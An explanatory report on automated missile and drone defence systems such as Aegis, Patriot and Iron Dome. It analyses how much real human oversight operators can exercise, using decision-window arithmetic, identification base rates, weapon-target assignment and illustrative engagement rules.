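# Automated missile and drone defence and the limits of human oversight in mass attacks

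## How automated interception works and where people can intervene

Air and missile defence means finding and destroying aircraft, missiles, shells and drones before they reach their targets. Modern systems join radars, computers and weapons, and the computers can go from detecting an attack to firing within seconds. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 such systems, reports that at least 89 militaries operate them. Crews still sit at the consoles, and a missile they let through may kill them or the people they protect, while a shot at the wrong object may kill an allied pilot or airline passengers. How much a crew can do to prevent either outcome depends on which steps the computer performs alone and on what the crew knows beyond the computer's output.

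The course of a single attack shows where people can step in. Suppose a cruise missile is flying low over the sea towards a destroyer.

### From radar echo to track

The ship's radar sends out pulses, and a processor separates the echoes of real objects from those of waves, rain and birds. No operator needs to do this on ships with Aegis, the main air defence system of American cruisers and destroyers. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a radar that detects objects automatically and can follow more than 100 of them while guiding missiles. People influence detection mostly beforehand, by choosing where the radar searches hardest and how strong an echo must be to count as a contact. A lower threshold detects small drones sooner but also produces more false contacts.

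The computer then links successive echoes into a track. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) describes a track on American warships as everything the system holds about one object: its position and velocity, its kind and type, and where possible whether it is friend or foe. Raw measurements jump about, so the software smooths them. Heavy smoothing gives a steady path that the computer can project far ahead, but the projection goes wrong when the object turns. Light smoothing follows the turn but makes predictions far ahead less accurate. Most combat systems therefore smooth the same data differently for different tasks.

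Each track should correspond to one object. When objects fly close together, or when two radars give slightly different positions for the same object, the computer may merge two objects into one track, split one object into two tracks, or attach a measurement to the wrong track. An operator can delete a false track, join duplicates, or assign more radar time to a doubtful track. Every later step uses the track, so any errors the operator misses carry forward.

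### Deciding what the object is

Classification determines what kind of object a track represents, such as an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile or a piece of debris. Identification determines whose it is. For both, the software compares the track's speed, height, heading and any radio emissions with rules that officers entered before the attack. The American navy calls these rules "doctrine". Some specify what further evidence the system needs before it may label a track hostile. Others, the preset engagement rules, specify which tracks it may fire on by itself.

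A person can change more at this step than at any other. An operator can correct the label, call the aircraft by radio, look up a flight plan, ask another ship or, given enough time, wait for a fighter pilot to look. The crew may also know things that the software uses poorly. Bath noted in 2020 that combat systems did little to combine background knowledge and intelligence numerically with the ship's own sensor data. Information about the likely enemy, its weapons and its habits entered mainly through the rules. If the situation has changed since those rules were written, the crew has to notice.

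Identification friend or foe (IFF) provides one important piece of evidence about whether an aircraft is friendly. An interrogator beside the radar transmits a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Military modes encrypt the exchange so that an enemy cannot easily forge a reply. A valid encrypted reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, provided the computer attaches it to the right track. Airliners carry civil transponders, which send unencrypted replies containing a code number and an altitude.

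A missing reply proves much less. An enemy does not answer, but neither does a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed, whose crew loaded yesterday's code or switched the set off to avoid giving away their position, or whose wing blocks the antenna. The interrogator may also be faulty. The chance that a silent track is hostile therefore depends on the mix of hostile and harmless traffic. If there are 200 friendly and civilian aircraft for each hostile one, and 2 per cent of the harmless aircraft fail to answer, four harmless aircraft are silent for every silent enemy, and only one silent track in five is hostile. If 200 hostile missiles arrive among the same 200 aircraft, about 98 per cent of silent tracks are hostile. An operator who fires on every silent track will then nearly always be right, but will still fire on the four harmless aircraft.

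### From ranking to result

Our missile is now labelled hostile. If other threats are also approaching, the computer ranks them all, typically by how soon each will arrive and what it could hit. Officers set the criteria in advance, and an operator can move a track up or down the list. The system may also leave some threats alone. Israel's Iron Dome, which defends against short-range rockets, predicts where each rocket will land and normally ignores those bound for open ground.

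Next, the system works out which weapons could stop the missile, how likely each is to succeed and how many remain. It must also reserve radar time, since most weapons need a more exact track than ordinary surveillance provides, and it revises the schedule as new threats appear. An operator can overrule the choice, for instance by holding back scarce missiles or jamming the attacker's guidance. On Aegis ships, operators select the weapon while the computer calculates the timing and the point of interception, according to *The shield of the fleet*, a US Navy article (Watermolen, 2025).

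Delay at this stage has a price, and Bath gives a simple formula from which one can work it out. Let *p* be the chance that one layer of defence destroys one threat, *L* the number of layers and *N* the number of threats. If all the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying every threat is

[1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*]^*N*.

If five threats approach and each layer of defence has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one, a single layer stops all five about 33 per cent of the time, two layers 82 per cent and three layers 96 per cent. A crew with two layers that forgoes the first shot to confirm its targets therefore cuts its chance of stopping all five from 82 to 33 per cent. These figures assume that the layers work independently. Real layers are not fully independent, since one decoy may fool several of them, but crews still face pressure to fire early.

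Some interceptors steer themselves as soon as the ship fires them. Others receive target data or steering commands from the ship, and with certain types the crew can use that link to break off the attack. The crew cannot call back a shell after firing it. For most weapons, then, the last dependable chance to prevent a mistake is before launch.

Finally, the radar checks whether the interception worked. If the track breaks up or drops away, the system can save the next layer's ammunition. If the track continues, the system schedules another shot, and an operator can order it sooner or forbid it. Wreckage complicates the check because a large falling fragment may look like an incoming missile for some seconds.

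### Consent, veto and automatic fire

The same sequence can run under three levels of human control, which differ in whether the system fires by default and whether a person can stop it. Under firing by consent, the system proposes an engagement and fires only if a person approves. Under firing unless vetoed, it fires by itself unless a person stops it in time. Under fully automatic firing, people switch the system on and set its rules, but nobody is in a position to stop an individual shot.

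Official terms match these only roughly. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and "operator-supervised" if it can select and engage targets itself while an operator can intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates these with "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", and uses "out of the loop" for weapons that need no further intervention. Bode and Watts, however, describe a person who approves targets chosen by the machine as *on* the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse the official categories. A government's statement that a human is "in the loop" therefore means little unless we know what that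 person does.

Even when a system needs an operator's consent to fire, the operator does not necessarily have to approve each shot separately. Under the American directive, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a whole class, such as every aircraft of one model. Presumably a single approval could cover a salvo of incoming missiles in the same way.

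One system can switch between levels of automation because the radar, computer and launcher stay the same, and only the last instruction changes: whether to wait for an operator to press a button before firing. Crews have good reason to want both options. A needless shot is the greater danger on a quiet day with airliners overhead, but in a mass attack a late shot may be. For example, the American Patriot missile battery has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote in an essay for the think tank CNAS (2017) that the semi-automatic mode went only slightly beyond the older Hawk system and kept the operator in the loop, while the automatic mode was a significant jump.

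This flexibility makes the systems hard for outsiders to check. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told the British Parliament in 2023 that open sources give a general idea of what a system can do but generally cannot be used to verify the operator's role in authorising a strike. A brochure may list an automatic mode that a unit never uses, or a ministry may describe only the consent mode.

Bode and Watts argue that consent can become a veto in practice, because an operator working with a machine-speed system has time only to object, whatever the procedure requires. Their evidence comes largely from engagements that went wrong, so it cannot show how often this happens. The two rules also still differ under time pressure, since a system that requires consent will not fire if the operator freezes. The argument is stronger as a description of habit. Someone who has approved a hundred correct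 proposals in a row, and has no time to examine the next, will probably approve that one too.

### The main families of systems

Ship guns are the last line of defence. The American Phalanx, in service since 1980, carries its own radar and a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun on one mount. It fires on objects approaching fast enough and on a course that could hit the ship, and does not use identification friend or foe (IFF). Ship missile systems such as Aegis have a much longer range and can intercept aircraft, cruise missiles and some ballistic missiles. They can also protect other ships.

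On land, Patriot batteries defend cities, bases and troops against aircraft and ballistic missiles, while Iron Dome intercepts cheaper, shorter-ranged rockets. Guns that shoot down rockets and mortar rounds protect single bases. The best-known is a trailer-mounted Phalanx, which the US Army sent to Iraq in 2005. Its shells self-destruct in the air so that they do not land on people nearby.

Counter-drone weapons are the newest and most varied family. Radar-directed guns fire shells that burst near the drone. Lasers hold a beam on the drone until some part burns through. Each shot costs little, but the laser cannot engage another target until it finishes. Interceptor drones ram the attacker or explode beside it. A pilot often steers them by video, and software sometimes handles the final approach. Governments are rushing to buy these weapons. Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected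 copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) that the American defence secretary issued a memo in November 2026 to reform the slow approval process for purchasing and fielding them.

### Automation before machine learning

Most of this automation is old. During the Second World War, American naval gunners tracked aircraft by hand, but their Mark 14 gunsight corrected for the distance a plane would travel while the shells were in the air. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles then left less time to respond. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying missiles, and navies concluded that they were reacting too slowly. The US Navy put the first Aegis test radar to sea in 1973 and accepted Phalanx at the end of the decade.

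Engineers could automate the task so early because much of it is geometry. A computer can use radar measurements and the laws of motion to calculate whether an object is approaching, how fast it is moving and where it will be in ten seconds. It can then tell a missile from a bird by applying a short list of thresholds, which programmers wrote by hand rather than having a computer learn them from examples. Loose use of the term "artificial intelligence" has obscured this history. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then head of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that "artificial intelligence" could be found in weapons from 15 or 20 years earlier, which stretches the term to cover a good deal of ordinary software.

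Machine learning, in which software derives its own criteria from large sets of examples, is now used in the first step of the sequence. Watermolen writes that it speeds up radar processing on Aegis and filters out background noise, which helps against cheap drones that are unpredictable and hard to target. The article gives no error rates, but the benefit is plausible, since a small, slow drone looks much more like a bird on radar than a missile does, and hand-written thresholds are bad at separating drones from birds. Machine learning also makes classifications harder for the crew to explain. An officer can see why a track crossed a speed limit written into a rule, but often nobody at the console can say which features of the echo produced a learned classifier's label or score.

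### What a real review of a shot requires

Critics and governments agree that pressing a button is weak proof of a decision. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, acknowledges that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the system recommends exercises "little, if any, judgment". Bode and Watts say the operator must understand how the system picks targets, grasp the situation and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice. In practice, a real review needs independent information, time, competence and the authority to refuse.

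Independent information is evidence that does not come from the label under review. If the screen shows a hostile missile and the operator confirms this by reading the speed and height of the same track, the label and the readings can share the same error. A camera image, a radio answer or a separate radar would provide an independent check. Another ship's screen may not, because navies want linked ships to show the same track number, position and identity so that they can coordinate their fire. Two crews can therefore agree because they are looking at the same mistaken track.

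The operator needs enough time to obtain and weigh that evidence, not just to press a key. Against a low, fast missile, the whole decision window may last well under a minute, and the operator must divide it among several threats.

A competent operator knows how the system fails, including which objects it tends to misclassify and what it does when data drop out. Operators can lose this knowledge after long periods of supervision. Watts describes operators who have gone from actively controlling the system to passively supervising it, and who on some occasions appear to have lost track of the situation and of how the system was choosing targets.

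Operators need the authority to refuse a shot in practice as well as in the manual. An operator who blocks a correct shot may lose the ship, while one who approves a wrong shot can cite the computer's recommendation in their defence. This encourages operators to approve shots unless commanders accept some mistaken refusals.

The United States argues that a person need not exercise judgment at the moment of firing. In its view, automation can free an operator from routine tasks to study the wider picture, and a commander uses judgment when deciding where and when to let the system fire by itself. This is reasonable for missiles over an empty sea, where almost anything that meets the criteria is a threat. The argument is weaker near an air route, because the commander has reviewed the kinds of object he expects when he enables automatic fire, and an aircraft that strays into the zone ten minutes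 later may not be one of them.

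## How much time an operator has: the arithmetic of a mass attack

A crew needs time to check a target against independent evidence, and geometry limits how much time it has. The check can begin only when the system has a usable track, and it must end while an interceptor can still reach the threat. Five quantities determine the length of this decision window, and an operator can change almost none of them once the attack has begun.

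### The decision window

Suppose the radar first detects a threat at distance *R*, flying straight at the ship or site at speed *v*. The interceptor flies at speed *u* and must meet the threat at distance *d* or farther out, so that the wreckage does no harm. The system needs *t* seconds to turn the first echoes into a labelled track and ready a launcher.

To find the last useful launch, work backwards from the meeting point. The interceptor takes *d*/*u* seconds to fly out to distance *d*, and in that time the threat covers *vd*/*u*. At the moment of launch, then, the threat can be no closer than

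*d* + *vd*/*u* = *d*(1 + *v*/*u*).

The threat needs (*R* − *d*(1 + *v*/*u*))/*v* seconds to get from first detection to that point. Processing uses up *t* of them, which leaves

decision window = (*R* − *d*(1 + *v*/*u*))/*v* − *t*.

The three cases in the table are illustrative and do not describe any particular weapon. In each, the interceptor flies at 900 metres per second, processing takes 10 seconds, and an operator needs 10 seconds to review one track.

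| Threat | *R* | *v* | *d* | Threat's distance at last launch | Decision window | Reviews by one operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 25 km | 300 m/s | 5 km | 6.7 km | 51 s | 5 |
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 25 km | 850 m/s | 5 km | 9.7 km | 8 s | 0 |
| Slow drone | 20 km | 50 m/s | 2 km | 2.1 km | 348 s | 34 |

The supersonic missile is less than three times as fast as the subsonic one but leaves the operator less than a sixth as much time, because its approach takes much less time while processing and the interceptor's flight take the same amount of time for both.

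A faster interceptor adds little time. Janes, the defence publisher, reported that a British Aster missile exceeded Mach 4, roughly 1,360 metres per second near sea level, when it destroyed a supersonic sea-skimming target in May 2025. Using that speed in the formula adds about two seconds to the supersonic case, which still leaves just too little time for one review. Earlier detection helps more. A radar 15 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 25 kilometres away, because the curve of the earth hides it at longer ranges. Raising the radar to 30 metres extends the range to about 32 kilometres and gives the crew another 8 seconds.

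Automating the early steps also speeds up processing, which leaves an operator more time to judge the later ones. If processing took 30 seconds instead of 10, the subsonic window would shrink to 31 seconds and the supersonic one would vanish. Ousborne, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, considered more automation essential to shorten reaction times against sea-skimming missiles, with commanders still directing and monitoring the whole process.

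Figures from real ships are of the same order. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a US Navy training text, allows less than a minute between detecting an anti-ship cruise missile and engaging it. In the subsonic case, the missile takes 61 seconds from first detection to the last launch point. Commander Justin Smith captained the destroyer USS *Mason* in the Red Sea in early 2024, when Yemen's Houthi movement was firing ballistic missiles at ships. He told CBS that his crew saw the missiles one to two minutes out and that he had 9 to 15 seconds to decide, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. His decision time was therefore at most a quarter of the warning time.

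A crew that waits for the last useful launch also gives up the chance of a second shot. In *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, Atkinson and Kress analyse shoot-look-shoot, a tactic in which the defender fires, checks whether the threat has survived and fires again only if it has. If the check takes 5 seconds, keeping a second shot against the subsonic missile means firing the first when the missile is still 10.9 kilometres away. This cuts the window from 51 seconds to 37 and the number of reviews from five to three. Against the supersonic missile, the crew would have to fire the first shot before the radar could detect the target. Against the slow drone, the crew loses only about 8 seconds out of 348.

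A crew with no time to check whether the first interceptor hit can fire two at once. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, this stops 96 per cent of threats, the same as shoot-look-shoot. But it always uses two interceptors per threat, while shoot-look-shoot uses 1.2 on average, because the crew needs the second only one time in five. A battery with 40 interceptors would run out after 20 threats instead of about 33. Atkinson and Kress put the price of an interceptor at between 2 and 10 million dollars, so slow decisions are expensive even when nobody dies as a result.

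Software can limit an operator's time more tightly than geometry does. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) simulated a group of drones and ground robots that could respond to a threat only after a human supervisor authorised the mission. When the authorisation came 0, 5 or 10 seconds after the first confirmed threat, the mission went ahead in every run. When it came after 20 seconds, the mission never went ahead, because the sighting had expired. The designers intended this, since acting on old evidence is dangerous, but whoever sets the expiry time also sets how long the supervisor has to decide.

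### Many threats and several operators

When several threats arrive together, operators must review them all within the same window. One operator has time to review five subsonic missiles, so 20 missiles require four operators. A single operator facing all 20 would have about two and a half seconds for each. One operator can review 34 slow drones, and three can review 100. Extra operators do not help against the supersonic missile, because each has 8 seconds for a task that takes 10.

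Speed and number are therefore separate problems. A commander can handle more threats by adding consoles or letting an operator approve whole groups. Neither measure helps if a threat arrives too fast for even one review. Countering such a threat requires earlier detection, a quicker review or a decision made beforehand.

If drones come in a stream, their arrival rate matters most. An operator who spends 10 seconds on each can keep up with six a minute for as long as concentration lasts. If ten a minute arrive, the backlog grows by four a minute. After eight or nine minutes, new drones begin to pass the last launch point before the operator gets to them.

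These staffing figures are optimistic because they assume that operators divide the tracks cleanly and that each has authority to fire. On the *Mason* the captain decided, so extra people at consoles could have gathered evidence for him but could not have made the decisions. Ten seconds also allows little more than a look at the screen. If calling an unknown aircraft by radio and waiting for its answer takes 30 seconds, the subsonic window allows time for one call.

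An attacker might try to overload a defence by sending fast missiles and slow drones together. In European Security & Defence's *Trade-offs in air defence system design* (2025), Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute in London argues that the difference in speed makes a converging attack unlikely. He adds that defenders use simpler weapons against drones than against ballistic missiles, so the two need not overload the same defences. An attacker could launch the drones hours earlier so that they arrive with the missiles, but this would give the defender early warning. Iran's Shahed drones gave Israel nine hours' warning in April 2024.

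### Matching interceptors to threats

While operators review tracks, the computer works out which weapon should fire at which threat. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem, and Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, state its standard form. Each threat *j* has a value Vⱼ, which reflects how much it matters to stop it. Weapon *i* has a probability pᵢⱼ of destroying it, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if that weapon fires at that threat and 0 if it does not. The computer looks for the assignment that makes

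Σⱼ Vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

as small as possible. The product is the chance that a threat survives every shot at it, and the sum adds up the value of what is likely to survive.

With 20 weapons and 20 threats there are 20^20 possible assignments, or about 10^26, far too many to try one by one. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, shows that the assignment problem becomes linear, and much easier, if each threat receives exactly one shot, because survival probabilities no longer have to be multiplied together. When several weapons may fire at one threat, the value of each shot depends on the others. If each shot has an 80 per cent chance of success, the first lowers the threat's chance of survival by 80 percentage points, the second by 16 and the third by about 3. The general problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method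 solves every large case quickly.

In practice, assigning weapons to targets has become fast. In 2007, *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reported exact solutions for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, handled 10,000 of each on a laptop. Pytlak and colleagues used that method on an eight-core processor to solve a case of 400 against 400 in about half a second. The worst cases remain slow, and one with 7,500 weapons and 5,000 targets took 19 minutes, but they are far larger than anything one battery could fight.

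The weak point is now the data that go into the formula. If the system has mislabelled an airliner as a missile, the formula counts it as a valuable target, and even a perfect solution will assign good interceptors to it.

An operator who spots such an error and refuses the shot may change the best plan for everything else. For example, two launchers might face two equally dangerous threats. Launcher A has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the first threat and an 80 per cent chance of stopping the second. Launcher B's chances are 70 and 20 per cent. The best plan sends A against the second threat and B against the first, which stops 1.5 threats on average, compared with 1.1 the other way round. Suppose the operator suspects that the second threat is a friendly aircraft and forbids that shot. If the system only cancels it, B fires alone and the first threat has a 30 per cent chance of getting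 through. If the system plans again, A can also fire at the first threat, which reduces that chance to 3 per cent, provided the refusal comes before the last useful moment for A to launch.

The effect is smaller when all weapons and threats are alike. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proves that in that case the best single salvo spreads the interceptors as evenly as possible across the threats. With 21 interceptors, each 80 per cent effective, and 10 threats, an even spread lets through 0.37 threats on average, while random assignment lets through 1.74. If an operator removes one threat from the target list, reassigning its two interceptors lowers the average number of the other nine that get through only from 0.33 to 0.26.

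Plans also change even when nobody rejects any part of them. Pytlak and colleagues have the computer plan several stages ahead, carry out the first, observe which threats survived and plan again. In their simulations of 400 weapons against 400 threats, about 40 threats survived whether or not the computer observed and replanned between stages. Replanning did roughly halve the total value of the surviving threats, because later shots went to the most dangerous ones. It made no real difference when 80 threats faced 20 weapons. In a real raid, new threats would appear during the engagement, but none did in these simulations.

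Assignments are even more likely to change when the interceptors are drones. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026) treats the first pairing of defenders with attackers as an initial guess, and several defenders may pursue the same attacker. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) reassigns defenders during the attack but limits switching, which can destabilise the defence. An operator who had to approve each pairing would have to approve a new one after every change. It makes more sense for the operator to decide which tracks the system may attack and for the computer to choose the pairings.

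At very short range, an operator may not have time even to check the targets that software chooses. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, used trial and error in simulation to train software that chose targets for four weapons facing 50 drones. On average, the protected zones suffered less damage than under a hand-written rule. Palmas offers the software as decision support that sends its rankings to another controller or a human operator. But the simulated drones start only about 100 metres from the line of weapons, and each weapon recharges in half a second. A person who needs 10 seconds per track could not check those choices one at a time.

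### How many alarms are false

Whether checking is worth the time depends partly on how many alarms are mistaken. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that during 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles.

Suppose the system recognises every real missile and misreads one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile. Then 41,000 sorties produce about four false alarms alongside the nine true ones. Nearly a third of the alarms are false, even though the system classifies 99.99 per cent of friendly sorties correctly. In general, with *F* friendly sorties, *M* missiles and an error rate *a*, the share of alarms that are false is *Fa*/(*Fa* + *M*).

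The assumed rate is plausible. Patriot batteries fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, after what the board called "a complex chain of events and failures". The rate was about one incident per 20,000 sorties. Some 60 Patriot units were watching the same airspace, and the board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault had many chances to occur.

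During a raid with few friendly aircraft in the air, the balance reverses and most alarms are real, just as most tracks that give no IFF reply are hostile. If 200 missiles arrive while 50 friendly aircraft are flying, the same error rate makes about one alarm in 40,000 false. Even if jamming and debris made the error rate a hundred times higher, only about one alarm in 400 would be false, although the risk to each friendly pilot would also be a hundred times higher.

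Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software. The Defense Science Board similarly thought this was necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to the conditions of 2003, and it recommended more operator control. It also expected future wars to bring missile and aircraft engagements at the same time, when neither balance between automation and operator control would be suitable for long.

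The benefit of a review also depends on the share of false alarms the reviewer catches and the share of real threats the reviewer wrongly refuses to engage. This kind of calculation cannot produce either figure, but suppose, for illustration, that they are 75 per cent and 5 per cent. With the Iraq figures, the reviewer would prevent about three mistaken engagements and block an average of 0.5 correct ones. In the raid of 200 missiles, at the original error rate, the same reviewer would prevent almost no mistaken engagements and block ten correct ones. Real reviewers may do much better or worse, depending partly on whether they have evidence beyond the system's own label.

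### Judgement before the window opens

The formula measures time from the moment the radar detects a particular threat, but commanders may know much earlier that an attack is coming. Israel's nine hours of warning did not lengthen the decision window for any single drone, but that kind of warning gives commanders time to divert airliners, ground aircraft that need not fly and adjust the preset engagement rules. They can also set up safe return corridors for friendly aircraft in advance, as the Defense Science Board recommended. Keeping friendly aircraft away from the defended area reduces the share of false alarms and the number of people at risk from them, and it takes none of the operator's time.

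People also choose some of the numbers in the assignment problem, such as how much more a hospital is worth than a fuel depot. In Norkin's models, planners can also set the highest acceptable chance that a given threat gets through. With interceptors that are 80 per cent effective, a ceiling of 5 per cent requires two shots at that threat, and a ceiling of 1 per cent requires three. These choices determine who gets protection when interceptors run short, and planners can debate them for weeks.

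Early decisions like these cannot cover every case. For example, a damaged fighter may return outside its corridor with a dead transponder, a situation not covered by any plan. The crew still has to decide whether to fire on that track within the time left in the decision window.

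## What the controls of deployed systems leave to the operator

A crew with seconds to decide can act only through the switches and displays in front of it. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual cleared for public release in 1994, describes the Patriot console in unusual detail, almost key by key. The manual is good evidence of how such controls work, but it covers the early software and can't be relied on for today's settings.

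### Patriot: modes, countdowns and vetoes

During a battle, the crew of a Patriot battery works in one truck-mounted cabin, where an officer and an enlisted operator each have a display console. One of them starts and monitors engagements, and the other is responsible for protecting friendly aircraft.

The crew selects the firing mode according to the unit's standing procedures, so commanders make much of this choice beforehand. In semiautomatic mode, the computer puts the most dangerous tracks in a queue and the operator presses a key to engage each one. In automatic mode, the computer works through the same queue and fires by itself unless an operator overrides it.

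A separate setting controls whether identification is automatic or manual. The Army preferred automatic identification because it considered the software faster, more reliable and more consistent than people, who could then concentrate on unusual cases. When semiautomatic firing is combined with automatic identification, the crew approves every shot, so a government could truthfully call this firing by consent even though the software chose which tracks to call hostile.

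The screen shows two countdowns for tracks in the queue. One runs to the last moment at which a launch could still protect the defended site. In automatic mode, the other runs to the moment when the system will fire, so it shows how long the operator has left to veto the launch. The computer re-sorts the queue every second, but the display keeps the old order until the operator presses a key. A blinking track number warns when the displayed order is out of date.

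A mass attack can also remove friendly aircraft from the air picture. When there are more tracks than the battalion's computer can hold, it first drops those relayed from elsewhere, then friendly tracks and distant hostile tracks that pose little threat. This saves capacity for the fight but makes friendly aircraft harder to protect.

An operator can stop an automatic engagement before launch by relabelling the track as a friend, since the system never fires on friends. Setting the whole area to "weapons hold" also works, but it stops automatic fire at real missiles there too. The manual also mentions "cease fire" and "engage hold" conditions for individual targets. Switching off the radar is the most drastic method, because it destroys any interceptors already in flight and the battery loses all its tracks.

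When automatic identification is on, marking a doubtful track "unknown" clears its previous label and lets the software classify the track again by its usual criteria. An operator who downgrades a hostile track to unknown may therefore see the software label it hostile again a few seconds later.

Automatic mode also fires in some cases where the Army wanted a person to wait. The computer can predict that a target will disappear behind a hill before the interceptor arrives, but it does not delay an automatic shot for that reason. In that case, the manual recommends that the operator wait for a better opportunity.

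Later public documents can be much vaguer. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter from an Army handbook, describes the firing sequence in a few lines. The computer identifies a target as hostile and sends a launch command, but those lines don't specify whether a person has to prompt the command.

### How a preset rule works

Preset engagement rules move part of the operator's work to before the attack. Suppose a ship's officers enter an illustrative rule that permits automatic fire at any track that meets all of these conditions:

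- it is within 25 kilometres of the ship, between north-west and north-east;
- it is flying faster than 200 metres per second;
- it is below 500 metres;
- it will pass within 2 kilometres of the ship if it keeps its heading;
- it has given no valid friendly IFF reply.

The computer repeats the test whenever the radar updates the track. To test direction, it calculates the expected passing distance as *r* sin *θ*, where *r* is the distance to the object and *θ* is the angle between the object's heading and a straight line to the ship. An object 20 kilometres away and 3 degrees off the line will pass about 1 kilometre from the ship, so it meets the condition. If the same object is 10 degrees off, it will pass about 3.5 kilometres away and will not meet the condition.

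The table applies the rule to six tracks, all inside the area and none answering IFF.

| Track | Speed | Altitude | Passing distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile | 280 m/s | 10 m | 0.3 km | Fires, correctly |
| Airliner at cruising height | 240 m/s | 10,500 m | 1 km | Holds fire, correctly |
| Friendly helicopter | 60 m/s | 100 m | 0.5 km | Holds fire, correctly |
| Damaged friendly jet returning low | 250 m/s | 300 m | 1.5 km | Fires, wrongly |
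| Attack drone | 50 m/s | 150 m | 0.2 km | Holds fire, wrongly |
| Missile diving from high altitude | 600 m/s | 8,000 m | 0.1 km | Holds fire, wrongly |

The altitude limit protects the airliner and the speed limit protects the helicopter, even if both have faulty transponders and the operator is busy elsewhere. But the rule will misclassify the damaged jet every time. It also responds far too late to the diving missile. In a 45-degree dive, the missile drops below 500 metres little more than a second before it hits the ship.

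Loosening the limits creates new errors. Lowering the minimum speed to 40 metres per second would make the drone a target, but also the helicopter. Raising the maximum altitude to 12,000 metres would do the same for the diving missile and the airliner. Officers could write a separate rule for steep dives, but only if they had anticipated that attack. They could also require a track to meet every condition for five seconds, which would screen out some false tracks. That delay would use 5 of the 51 seconds available against the subsonic missile in the earlier timing example, and 5 of the 8 seconds available against the supersonic one.

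Patriot's software, as the U.S. Army described it in 1987, labels a track by its total points, so the track doesn't have to meet every condition at once. It gains points for friendly behaviour, such as keeping to a safe corridor, and loses them for hostile signs, such as coming from enemy airspace or jamming the radar. Officers choose among three sets of point values, for peacetime, heightened alert and war, so the same flight can receive different labels depending on the set in use. The actual values are classified.

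To illustrate with invented values, suppose a track is labelled hostile when its total is −5 or lower. Entering restricted airspace subtracts 3 points, appearing suddenly at low level subtracts another 3, and flying in a safe corridor adds 4. A damaged fighter that enters restricted airspace and appears suddenly at low level has a total of −6 outside its corridor and is labelled hostile. Inside the corridor, its total is −2 and it remains unknown. If the aircraft sends a valid encrypted IFF reply, the software automatically labels it a "true friend", even in manual identification mode.

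The label must then pass a second test, which depends on the firing status that officers have given the area:

| Label | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | No automatic fire | Automatic fire allowed | Automatic fire allowed |
| Unknown | No automatic fire | No automatic fire | Automatic fire allowed |
| Friend | No automatic fire | No automatic fire | No automatic fire |

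The system can fire automatically on our damaged fighter outside its corridor under either "tight" or "free", but inside the corridor only under "free". If nobody selects a status, the system uses "tight". Officers can set different statuses for different blocks of airspace, such as "hold" where friendly aircraft refuel.

A points system can tolerate one irregularity where a strict rule would not, but it depends on people outside the cabin, because friendly pilots must know the corridors and be able to stay in them. An enemy pilot who learns where the corridors are can earn the same points by flying in them.

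### Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome

Aegis crews enter their rules as "doctrine statements". According to *Fire Control Systems*, a US Navy training text, these set automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. This should allow a ship to reserve automatic fire for one kind of track, such as a fast sea-skimming missile, and leave the rest to people. The Patriot manual instead describes one mode setting for the whole battery, with labels and areas then limiting what the battery may fire on.

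A ship's fire control system can be set to automatic when the ship is not ready to fire. *Weapon Posture 1*, a US Navy training slide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes a state of readiness in which commanders may allow the system to track and engage automatically, but operators must still take further steps before any weapon can fire. A photograph of a console marked "auto" would therefore be weak evidence that the ship could fire without further action by its operators.

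The U.S. Navy expects its own crews to know what a system can and cannot do in manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation, and *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for combat-system manuals, requires writers to describe this. The Navy's public description of Aegis as a total weapon system "from detection to kill" does not specify which of these modes a ship is using.

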